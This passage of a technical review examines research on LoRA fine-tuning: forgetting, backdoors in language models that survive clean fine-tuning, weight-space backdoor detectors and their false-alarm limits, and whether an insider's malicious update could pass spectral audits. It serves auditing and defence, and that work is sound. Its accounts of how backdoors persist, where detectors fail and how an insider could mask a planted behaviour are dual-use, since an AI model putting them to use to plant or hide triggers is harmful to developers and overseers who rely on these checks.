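Xie and Alanwar then tried capping α before training, with a separate cap for each matrix based on its threshold. On Mistral, this reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 and left maths accuracy at least as good. But using a single lower α for every matrix, matched to the same average strength, did about as well. If crossing the threshold were the main problem, caps aimed at the matrices most likely to cross it should have worked clearly better. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that most of the gain came from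 lowering the overall strength.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) explain forgetting without relying on intruder dimensions. They analyse a simplified transformer that applies the same attention matrices at every layer, so the tokens' internal representations gradually gather into clusters. An adapter changes where the representations gather, and the researchers treat that shift as a stand-in for forgetting. In this model, the shift depends on the size of the update, the gap between the largest eigenvalues of one attention matrix, and the number of layers over which a small change can grow.

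They also added random updates with ranks from 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The loss rose steeply once the update's Frobenius norm passed a threshold that was about the same for every rank. This is hard to explain if intruders cause the forgetting. At equal norm, a rank-4 update's typical singular value is eight times that of a rank-256 update, so it should create intruders, and cause forgetting, at a much smaller norm.

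In trained adapters, rank did affect forgetting, and the updates overlapped with the strongest original direction of the attention matrix more than random updates would. During training, the first layer where the adapted model's internal representations differed from the original's by more than 20% moved from about layer 28 to about layer 16. Koubbi and colleagues think that training steers updates towards directions the model already depends on. An update aligned with the strongest original directions creates no intruder, so this would be a separate cause of forgetting.

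Full fine-tuning provides further evidence that forgetting does not require intruders. It almost never created them among the strongest directions, yet it forgot more than LoRA on all six RoBERTa tasks. The rescaling experiment does show that an intruder's strength in a trained model contributes to forgetting. But Shuttleworth and colleagues go too far in claiming that LoRA's forgetting is "vastly localized" to intruders, since weakening the strongest one in each matrix removed at most about half of the forgetting. Much of the harm probably comes from the strength of the update, and intruders are a sign of that strength.

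### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Forgetting less is a disadvantage when a model has learned something that should be removed. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) considers a developer who unknowingly starts from a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker has trained the model to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appears in the input, but has no control over the developer's fine-tuning.

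The models were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, and the trigger was either a rare token or an ordinary sentence about watching a film. The models classified film reviews (SST-2) and product reviews (CR) as positive or negative, and judged whether sentences were grammatical (CoLA). Before the clean fine-tuning, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The table shows how often the rare-token trigger still worked afterwards. RoRA is the defence Luong and Chen propose.

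| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SST-2 | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT-large | CR | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT-large | CoLA | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | CR | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | CoLA | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA | SST-2 | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA | CR | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
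| LLaMA | CoLA | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

Clean training with LoRA left the backdoor almost intact in every case. With the sentence trigger, the attack still worked at least 84% of the time. Full fine-tuning worked better but was unreliable. The attack's success rate afterwards ranged from 9% to 100% across both triggers, and on CoLA it stayed at 98% or more.

The comparison between methods favours RoRA because Luong and Chen took the LoRA and full fine-tuning results from a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, but reported the best of several runs of their own for RoRA. This advantage is probably too small to explain a fall in the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to single figures. In their own ablation tests, with LLaMA on SST-2, a LoRA baseline also left the rate at 100%.

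### Why the adapter fails to remove the backdoor

Other researchers had blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen blame the strength and direction of the update instead, and derive a condition for removing a backdoor from a single linear classifier with weights W₀ + sBA, where s = α/r. The correct label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input if:

s > ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ₁(W₀) / σ₁(BA)

The last fraction compares the largest singular values of the original matrix and the update. The other terms are numbers between 0 and 1:

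- ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the update pushes a clean input towards the correct label.
- ρ_tr is how much the trigger can disturb the update's push.

Suppose these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the original matrix's largest singular value is 20 times the update's. Then s must exceed 2.5 × 20 = 50. The BERT and RoBERTa adapters used α = 16 and r = 8, so their s was 2. (This threshold concerns the model's choice of label, and is separate from the critical strength for creating a new direction.)

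The proof requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's push, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. The result holds once the assumption is corrected. It gives a sufficient update strength, though a weaker update might also work, and it applies to one linear layer rather than a whole language model.

Luong and Chen measured both parts of their explanation, strength and direction. In BERT and RoBERTa, the adapters' largest singular values were far below those of the original matrices in every layer. The updates' leading directions had low but nonzero similarity to the 32 strongest original directions. The evidence on direction is weaker than that on strength, because they did not identify which original directions respond to the trigger, and a random direction would also have some similarity.

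Multiplying a trained LLaMA adapter's update by larger and larger factors s confirmed the effect of strength. The attack succeeded almost every time at first, then failed abruptly once the update was strong enough. At s = 128, accuracy on clean inputs had also fallen.

They also suggest that LoRA makes only weak updates because the poisoned models could already do much of the task. This fits the poisoned BERT model, which scored 86% on CR before any clean training, but not the poisoned LLaMA model, which scored only 51% on SST-2, close to guessing. LoRA raised the LLaMA model's score to 96% without weakening the backdoor, so an adapter can learn much about a task and still leave the backdoor in place.

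Full fine-tuning doesn't fit well with the idea that strength is decisive, because its updates stayed far below the critical strength in Xie and Alanwar's measurements. If it removes backdoors more often than LoRA, it probably does so in another way, such as by cancelling the weights that respond to the trigger. Luong and Chen mention direct cancellation as a possibility but leave it out of their analysis. They also don't report the singular values of fully fine-tuned updates, which would have tested their explanation.

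### A stronger adapter as a defence

RoRA, or Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation, makes three changes to ordinary LoRA:

1. During training, it randomly switches off about a tenth of the original weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself.
2. It penalises overlap between the adapter and the original singular directions.
3. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the original matrix.

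Most of the benefit came from the first change. With RoBERTa on SST-2, that change alone reduced the success rate of the rare-token attack from 99.7% to 10.3%, and the full method reduced it to 6.5%. The overlap penalty alone reduced it to 13.4% but did almost nothing against the sentence trigger, which still worked 93.8% of the time. As written, the penalty covers all the singular directions. For a square matrix of full rank, this is the same as penalising the size of A and B, so the penalty could favour new directions only if it covered just some of the original ones.

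With the defence, the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa on CoLA. How well the defence works also depends on how many of the original weights it switches off. In LLaMA, switching off 5% instead of 10% left the rare-token attack working 54% of the time on SST-2. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure how often the attack works, and so has no direct way to tell that a setting has failed.

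RoRA scales up the update so far that it can create intruder dimensions. It could also damage abilities outside the fine-tuning task, a problem that LoRA is supposed to avoid. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the fine-tuning task, so the effect on general ability is unknown.

### Cleaning up a suspect model

Later fine-tuning with a standard adapter cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, even with clean training data and excellent task accuracy. A loss of general ability does not show that the backdoor is gone either, because a model can forget some things and keep others. A developer who suspects a backdoor would need to test for the planted behaviour directly or return to a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering.

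None of these studies tried to remove a planted behaviour by shrinking intruders. This might be a more targeted repair, especially if an insider planted the behaviour with a strong adapter and then merged it. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues changed intruders that came from ordinary tasks, much of the task ability often survived, so a planted behaviour might survive too.

The evidence on backdoors comes from classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Luong and Chen say that their models are of moderate size, and that very large language models and newer attacks that adapt to the defence remain untested. They also did not test models that write long answers or carry out tasks. A hidden goal would be even harder to study this way, because it may have no single trigger or wrong answer. Luong and Chen's condition for removal compares the scores of one correct label and one label chosen by the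 attacker, so a researcher studying a hidden goal would first have to find something equivalent to measure.

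## Whether a backdoor changes the shape of an adapter

Developers can't rely on further fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, so it helps to find one before anyone uses the adapter. Running the model can miss it, because the test inputs may not contain the trigger. Some researchers have therefore built detectors that examine only an adapter's weights. These detectors did extremely well in most of their designers' own tests, but two studies from 2026 disagree about what a backdoor does to the weights. One found that it concentrates the update in fewer directions, while the other found that it makes the update larger and hardly changes how concentrated it is.

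### A classifier that reads whole matrices

An earlier detector, *PEFTGuard*, makes the fewest assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on adapters labelled clean or backdoored, without specifying which differences to look for. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

PEFTGuard works in three steps:

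1. It multiplies B by A to get ΔW for two of the attention matrices (query and value) in every layer.
2. It stacks these updates into one block. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the block contains 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about a billion numbers.
3. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the block, condenses it. Further layers turn the result into a verdict.

ΔW has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, so one classifier can handle adapters of every rank. It works without the training data and without running the language model.

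To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several tasks, attack types, base models and adapter designs. On LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every combination of dataset and attack. An older method, which examines a model's internal responses to chosen queries, scored 51% on a set of adapters that PEFTGuard classified perfectly. On one dataset, PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

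These results show that a network with a billion inputs can detect a backdoor from an adapter's weights, but not which features of the weights it uses. When the researchers replaced the network's convolutional layer with one that averages blocks of entries, accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, no better than guessing. When they instead kept only the largest entry in each block, accuracy was 89%. Unusually large entries may therefore carry some of the signal, although this test used only one set of adapters.

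### Twenty numbers from one layer

A detector based on a few known statistics is easier to interpret. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, proposed one and later revised it. The revised detector looks at the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in a single layer. For each matrix it computes five statistics of ΔW, which gives 20 numbers per adapter:

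- **Leading singular value:** σ₁, the strength of the strongest direction.
- **Frobenius norm:** the overall size of the update.
- **Energy concentration:** σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), the strongest direction's share of the total.
- **Spectral entropy:** −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is highest when they are all equal.
- **Kurtosis:** how far the matrix's entries depart from a bell curve by having a few extreme values.

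The researchers reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so they expected training to store it in the weights as one dominant mapping. The following example starts with a rank-16 update whose singular values are equal and strengthens it in two ways, first as they expected and then in an alternative way.

| Update | Singular values | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
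|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sixteen of 1 | 4.0 | 6.3% | 2.77 |
| One direction stronger | One of 4, fifteen of 1 | 5.6 | 21.1% | 2.65 |
| All directions stronger | Sixteen of 1.39 | 5.6 | 6.3% | 2.77 |

Both changes increase the norm by the same amount, but only the first changes the concentration and entropy. A detector should therefore measure the update's shape if backdoors work like the first change, and its size if they work like the second.

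Kurtosis differs from the other four statistics because the singular values don't determine it. A 100 by 100 identity matrix and a random rotation of the same size both have 100 singular values of 1, but the identity matrix has a kurtosis of about 98 and the rotation about 3. Two updates with identical spectra can therefore differ in kurtosis, which this detector measures.

The detector rescales each of the 20 numbers according to how it varies among the calibration adapters. It then combines them using logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total t into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The calibration adapters also determine the weights and the score above which the detector flags an adapter.

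For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. When they tried the statistics one at a time, concentration, entropy and kurtosis separated poisoned from benign adapters better than the norm did, although the best single statistic varied between families. This fits their idea that a backdoor changes an update's shape.

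The first version of the study covered only Llama-3.2-3B, and its detector was less accurate, classifying 97 of 100 test adapters correctly. The detector added the four updates together before computing the five statistics, which can hide a signal if the updates partly cancel. Kurtosis and concentration received about 80% of the total weight.

That version also includes a worked example with inconsistent numbers. The example adapter has a leading singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, so its singular values must add up to about 9.2. A matrix's Frobenius norm can't exceed the sum of its singular values, but the example gives a norm of 12.3. The figures may be only illustrative and don't affect the revised results, but the error makes it more important for someone else to reproduce the study.

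The perfect score also comes from a fairly easy test. According to the paper's first version, the benign test adapters were new but had been trained on four datasets that the researchers also used for calibration. The detector might do worse on adapters trained on an unfamiliar subject.

The detector reads only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. The researchers combined four measures into a score from 0 to 1. For rank-16 adapters, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered much less: at layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. At least half of the score comes from probes, small classifiers trained to tell benign from poisoned cases, so it doesn't directly measure the detector's accuracy. But it suggests that one could infer little about changes in early layers from a result at layer 21.

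Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They leave open how well the detector would work against an attacker who trained an adapter to pass it.

### Larger updates with little change in shape

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a May 2026 preprint by Travis Lelle, tests the same idea and rejects it. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to label users' prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. Four adapters were clean and 30 were poisoned, with three random seeds at each of ten poisoning levels.

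These adapters changed all seven large matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, 196 in total. For each update, Lelle computed the norm, adjusted for matrix size, and several measures of spectral shape. He then summarised these across the adapter, for example by their average or standard deviation, which gave 19 candidate statistics.

Update sizes varied more from matrix to matrix in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one, so the standard deviation of the norms separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The average norm did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.98. Measures of concentration did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that the data "decisively rejected" the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction.

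That conclusion is too strong. Entropy also measures how concentrated a spectrum is, and it had an AUC of 0.92 in the feed-forward matrices. It was lower in the poisoned adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would predict. The estimates for concentration are also very uncertain. With four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, the AUC of a useless statistic has a standard error of about 0.16, so an AUC of 0.6 doesn't rule out that a statistic is moderately useful.

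The perfect result for the spread of norms is unlikely to be luck. There are 46,376 ways to choose four adapters from 34, so a meaningless statistic would have a 1 in 23,188 chance of placing the four clean ones all at the bottom or all at the top. Even after trying 19 statistics, the chance that any of them would do so is at most about 1 in 1,200. (This treats the adapters as independent, which isn't quite true because many share a seed.)

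But the margin between the groups is narrow. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of one ten-thousandth. By Lelle's own figures, the gap of 0.010 is only about a third of the range among the four clean adapters, though he describes it as roughly ten times their spread. One more clean adapter could easily fall inside the gap or above it.

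### Why the two studies disagree

Likely explanations for the disagreement between the two studies are differences in the adapters and in how the researchers summarised them. Different definitions of concentration don't explain it. One of Lelle's measures is the largest singular value divided by the average. For a rank-16 adapter, with the average taken over its 16 singular values, this is exactly 16 times the energy concentration used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, so both measures rank matrices in the same order.

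The range of clean training data probably explains much of the difference in how useful the norm was. Lelle trained every adapter on the same 546 examples, plus poisoned ones for the backdoored adapters, with the same settings for 200 steps. The clean adapters were almost identical in size, so a backdoor stood out even though it increased the average norm of each type of matrix by only 0.4% to 2.9%. The other study's benign adapters came from eight datasets, including chat, maths, code and question answering. Different training data can move the weights by different amounts, which would hide a change of a few per cent. Shape may have varied less than the norm across those datasets.

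The payload, which is what the backdoor makes the model do, also differed. Lelle's backdoor makes the classifier answer "benign", one of the two answers it already gives, so the adapter only has to connect a new input to an existing output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used payloads such as the word "HACKED", which is unrelated to the model's ordinary tasks. Teaching a model to produce such a word might need a separate strong direction, and they found signs of the payload's vocabulary in the leading direction when poisoning was heavy. A hidden change in judgement could be closer to Lelle's case, because it could work entirely through answers the model already gives.

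The studies also looked at different parts of the model. Lelle found that, on average, poisoning enlarged the feed-forward updates by 1.9% to 2.9% and the attention updates by 0.4% to 1.4%. He then replaced the outputs of some matrices in one poisoned adapter with those from a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. This experiment used only one pair of adapters and didn't test the other attention matrices.

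Training can store a backdoor only in the weights it is allowed to change. Lelle's adapters could store it in the feed-forward matrices, while those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues changed only attention. Their description of the layer tests also implies that each adapter changed just one layer. If so, each had only four matrices to hold both the ordinary task and the backdoor, while each of Lelle's had 196. A strong direction is more likely to stand out in four matrices than in 196, especially after averaging. If one matrix's concentration rose from 20% to 60% and the others stayed the same, the average over 196 matrices would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

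No one has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time. A useful first step would be to compute the 20 attention statistics for Lelle's adapters and his norm statistics for the others. This would show whether the disagreement comes from the adapters or the choice of statistics, and it requires no new training. A second experiment could keep the clean data and training settings fixed and change only the payload.

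### Other models, ranks and adapter types

A detector is much more useful if it works beyond the adapters used to calibrate it. Lelle repeated his study on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model. The table gives the AUC of each statistic, and the column headings give the number of clean and poisoned adapters.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4, 30) | Qwen 7B (4, 19) | Llama 1B (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
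| Spread of norms | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average norm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average norm, feed-forward | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Average participation ratio | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The spread of norms worked perfectly on the first model but was of little use on the other two. On Qwen 7B, none of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70. The best one detected only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones.

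The weak signal on Qwen 7B seems to be due to the random seed. Poisoning shifted the spread of norms by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller Qwen model, but by only about a quarter of it in the larger one. For a given seed, the statistic hardly changed as Lelle increased the poisoning, while changing the seed could move it more than twice as far. The backdoors worked well, so a failed attack doesn't explain the weak signal. Lelle's other detector, which runs the model on a set of test inputs, flagged all six poisoned Qwen 7B adapters he tried it on, with its threshold unchanged.

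The perfect scores on Llama 1B are weak evidence. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, a meaningless statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Lelle reports ten statistics for this model, so we expect about one perfect score by luck. Four had perfect scores, but three of those were average norms over overlapping sets of matrices, so they count as little more than one result.

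Changing the adapter's rank causes a different problem. On Qwen 1.5B, the spread of norms still separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but the values moved. They are again in units of one ten-thousandth:

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.02 to 1.05 | 1.06 to 1.12 |
| 32 | 1.26 to 1.28 | 1.30 to 1.34 |

The threshold from rank 16 would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. Lelle recommends reading the rank from an adapter's settings file and using a separate threshold for each rank. His formula leaves out the scaling factor α/r. With α fixed at 16, including it would double the values at rank 8 and halve those at rank 32. This would reverse the order of the ranks, but each would still need its own threshold.

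PEFTGuard coped better with changes of rank. After training only on rank-256 adapters, it classified at least 96% correctly at every other rank tested, from 8 to 2048. It also transferred well to some variants of LoRA but not to all of them. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters gave these results:

| Adapter type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 1.00 |
| QLoRA | 100% | 1.00 |
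| LoRA+ | 99% | 1.00 |
| DoRA | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| AdaLoRA | 50% | 0.00 |

A classifier trained on LoRA adapters had 50% accuracy on AdaLoRA adapters. Its AUC was zero, which means it scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on AdaLoRA adapters directly, its accuracy was 100%, so these adapters do contain a usable signal. The researchers suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank alters the pattern a backdoor leaves.

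PEFTGuard was also much weaker against types of attack missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on each of four attack types and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was below 65%, and in six it was exactly 50%. The AUCs for those 11 were higher, at 0.66 to 0.97, so the classifiers' scores often separated backdoored adapters from clean ones fairly well, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Training on three attack types together, with a method that pushes clean and backdoored examples further apart, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. But all four attacks were meant to make the adapted model misclassify its input, so it is harder to predict how PEFTGuard would perform on an entirely different kind of hidden behaviour.

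None of these detectors can be used unchanged on a different base model. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the size of its input changes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters from their three model families and found that the family affected the five statistics more than poisoning did, so they calibrate a separate detector for each family.

All three studies examined only adapters, so their results may not apply to full fine-tuning. An auditor could compute the same statistics from a full update, but its much higher rank would change the normal values of concentration and entropy. Someone would have to train clean and backdoored models with full fine-tuning to find out whether a backdoor shifts those values enough to detect.

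### False alarms when backdoors are rare

The revised detector flagged none of the 50 benign test adapters in each model family. That doesn't mean its false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 5.8% for n = 50 and 53% for Lelle's four clean adapters. Even the 53% limit isn't guaranteed to hold, because his threshold was the highest value among those same four adapters and so couldn't have flagged any of them.

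Suppose an online library screens 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are malicious:

| Clean adapters tested without a false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | About 5,300 |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 580 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

With a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, a detector that caught all 10 malicious adapters would flag about 590 in total, so only about 1 flagged adapter in 60 would be malicious. The screen would still be useful, because it would cut the number of adapters needing closer inspection by 94%, but a flag alone would be very weak evidence against whoever made the adapter. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, and showing that would require testing around 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

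The true rate could be far below the 5.8% upper limit, but that limit applies only to adapters like those in the test. The adapters in a public library vary in rank, subject, training length and learning rate, and the rank-16 threshold in Lelle's study shows how badly a detector can fail when only one of these changes. The first version of the other detector raised one false alarm in 50, which is exactly 2%, though its designers describe it as "under 2%". That result allows a true rate of up to 9.1%. PEFTGuard's perfect scores are no more certain than the revised detector's. Its main test sets seem to have contained about 100 adapters each, so if half were clean, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is also 5.8%.

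Detectors could raise more false alarms on harmless adapters that resemble backdoored ones. A company might train a model to switch formats when a message contains a certain code, or to give a fixed reply when someone mentions a particular product. Such a rule links a specific input to a specific output, as a backdoor does. The clean adapters in these studies came from ordinary task data, so the tests don't show whether the detectors can tell a malicious rule from a harmless one. Including adapters with harmless rules in a benchmark would show how much the weights reveal about intent.

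A developer checking its own staff's work has far fewer adapters to examine than a public library. In a review of 20 clean training runs, a false-alarm rate of 5.8% would produce about one false alarm, which could mean investigating an innocent colleague. But the developer can make a closer comparison than a library can, by repeating the training run on data it trusts, with the same settings and random seed, and comparing the two updates. In Lelle's Qwen 7B adapters, matching the seed would have removed the largest source of variation, though he didn't test whether the backdoors would then have stood out.

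## Whether a malicious update could look like legitimate training

A developer reviewing its own staff's training runs faces a different attacker from the stranger who uploads a poisoned adapter to a public library. An insider is authorised to open the training code and checkpoints, so doing so does not look suspicious. The insider may also help decide how to train the model, including whether to use LoRA or full fine-tuning, and can add a hidden behaviour to an update the developer already plans to make. The auditor then has to decide whether an update with a known legitimate purpose also contains a hidden behaviour.

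How much an insider can do depends on which parts of the process they can reach. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists the routes by which a hidden trigger rule can enter a model, including the labels on the training examples, training inputs chosen to fit the rule, the random numbers used in training, and the weights themselves. An outsider who contributes data can use only the labels and inputs, while an insider may also control the random numbers or edit the weights.

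### Defining indistinguishability

Indistinguishability is a relation between two distributions, not a property of a single update. Let P be the distribution of singular-value spectra from legitimate training runs, and Q the distribution from runs in which the insider also plants the behaviour. Malicious updates are spectrally indistinguishable from legitimate ones if P and Q are the same, so that no test on singular values does better than chance.

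Whether a malicious update could look like legitimate training depends first on the reference class, the set of legitimate runs that defines P. In one of the earlier studies, ordinary rank-32 adapters looked malicious when compared with rank-16 ones, so a claim of indistinguishability means little until someone says which runs count as legitimate. The answer also depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor with the whole update can compute much more than its spectrum, so two sets of updates with identical spectra can still be easy to tell apart.

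If one test fails to separate malicious from legitimate updates, another might still succeed. Suppose a statistic is always medium for legitimate updates, but for malicious ones it is low half the time and high the other half. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance, but a test that flagged both extremes would make no mistakes.

The best possible test has a simple limit. A test flags an update if its result falls in some set R. Its false-positive rate is P(R), the share of legitimate updates in R, and its false-negative rate is 1 − Q(R), the share of malicious updates outside R. The two rates add up to:

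1 − [Q(R) − P(R)]

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV, is the largest value that Q(R) − P(R) can take for any set R. Therefore:

false-positive rate + false-negative rate ≥ 1 − TV

If P and Q are the same, TV is 0 and every test has error rates that add up to at least 1, which is no better than flagging updates at random. If they don't overlap at all, TV is 1 and a perfect test exists. For a statistic with a few possible values, TV is half the sum of the differences between the two columns of probabilities:

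| Concentration of the update | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 40% |

Here TV is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, so the false positive and false negative rates of any test based on this statistic must add up to at least 70%. Flagging only high values gives 10% false positives and 60% false negatives. Flagging medium values as well lowers false negatives to 30% but raises false positives to 40%, so the total is still 70%.

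Small differences between P and Q in each matrix can add up across a model. Suppose 10% of matrices in a legitimate update have some mark and 12% in a malicious one. For one matrix, TV is only 0.02, and the lowest possible sum of the error rates is 0.98. If the matrices were independent, counting the marks across 196 of them would raise TV to about 0.35 and lower the minimum sum to 0.65. Matrices in the same model aren't independent, so the gain would probably be smaller. But to be safe from spectral tests, an insider's update would still have to match legitimate ones across all the matrices together.

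### The same singular values with a different effect

You can't tell what an update does from its singular values. For example, a toy model might have two inputs, the strength of an ordinary request and the strength of a trigger, and two outputs, the scores of a safe and an unsafe answer. It gives whichever answer scores higher. The original matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it passes the inputs through unchanged.

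| Update added (rows) | Spectrum of the update | Spectrum of the updated matrix | Safe and unsafe scores, no trigger (2, 0) | Safe and unsafe scores, with trigger (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| (3, 0), (0, 0) | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
| (0, 0), (0, 3) | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 4 |

The first update makes the safe answer stronger for both inputs. The second has no effect unless the trigger is present, and then the unsafe answer scores higher than the safe one. The two updates have the same singular values, and so do the two updated matrices, so no test on either set of singular values could distinguish the backdoor from the safety improvement.

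Larger matrices leave even more room for this. A 4096 by 4096 update has 4,096 singular values but nearly 16.8 million entries. The singular directions, which the spectrum leaves out, hold almost all the remaining information.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, by Muhammad Usman Altaf, tests this in a real model. The developers' post-training raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on GSM8K from 59.5% to 64.5%. Altaf then built another update with the same singular values in every matrix but random directions. Adding it to the base model cut the score to 5.8%.

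Altaf also found a naturally occurring example. The main published version of the OLMo 2 1B base model was unrelated to the fine-tuned model that was supposed to descend from it. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, whereas a real parent and child have 0.99 or more. Yet the spectrum of their difference looked much like that of a fine-tuning update. Its stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest) was 0.077 of the maximum rank, compared with 0.080 for the real update. An auditor who looked only at the shape of the spectrum could have missed that the published base model was not the fine-tuned model's parent.

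None of this shows that an insider could train a useful malicious update with a legitimate-looking spectrum. The toy example proves only that such matrices exist. In a real model, the update would have to produce the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears, preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and match legitimate spectra over many runs. Altaf's random directions met the spectral condition but ruined the model, so most updates with a legitimate spectrum are probably useless to an attacker, though training might still find a rare exception.

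### The argument for a hidden update

The case that an insider could succeed rests on four premises:

1. The insider can choose the training method.
2. The method controls the spectral marks that separate LoRA from full fine-tuning.
3. Planting the behaviour adds no mark that the insider can't avoid.
4. Legitimate updates vary enough to cover any difference that remains.

If all four premises hold for some reference class, spectral tests are useless for that class. The premises about the training method are well supported, but each helps the insider less than it seems to. The conclusion also depends on the premises about planting the behaviour and about natural variation, which are unproven.

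### Choosing the training method

An insider who writes the training configuration can often switch between LoRA and full fine-tuning by changing a few lines. They may not need to change anything if the planned run already uses a method that suits them.

But the run's records may contradict the choice of method. If they describe full fine-tuning but the difference between the checkpoints has rank 16 in every matrix, they are almost certainly wrong. The reverse mismatch is just as clear, because a single rank-16 adapter can't produce an update with thousands of strong directions. The auditor can also check which parts of the model changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, notes that LoRA left the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights untouched in its run.

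A mismatch between the weights and the training records gives the auditor a specific question, which can be answered without a theory of what backdoors look like. It doesn't prove malice, because people also forget to update documents. To avoid the question, an insider has to use the method the records describe or falsify the records too. Full fine-tuning of a large model also takes far more memory than training an adapter, so colleagues who manage the hardware may notice a switch from one to the other.

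### Marks left by the method and the data

Full fine-tuning produces the kind of diffuse update that *The Intruder Threshold* measured, whether the person using it is a malicious insider or an honest colleague. An investigator can therefore infer almost nothing about intent from the traces that the training method leaves in the weights.

The training data also shapes an update. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models on Wikipedia articles, then repeated the training with the words of each article in random order, keeping the optimiser settings and number of training tokens the same. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction held 4.0% of the update's energy after ordinary text and 9.0% after scrambled text; in SmolLM2-360M, it held 9.6% and 21.0%. Altaf couldn't explain the difference, but it shows that the data can leave a clear spectral mark even when the method is fixed. An insider who matches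 the declared method may therefore still leave marks through the data or other tampering used to plant the behaviour.

### Whether planting a behaviour must leave a mark

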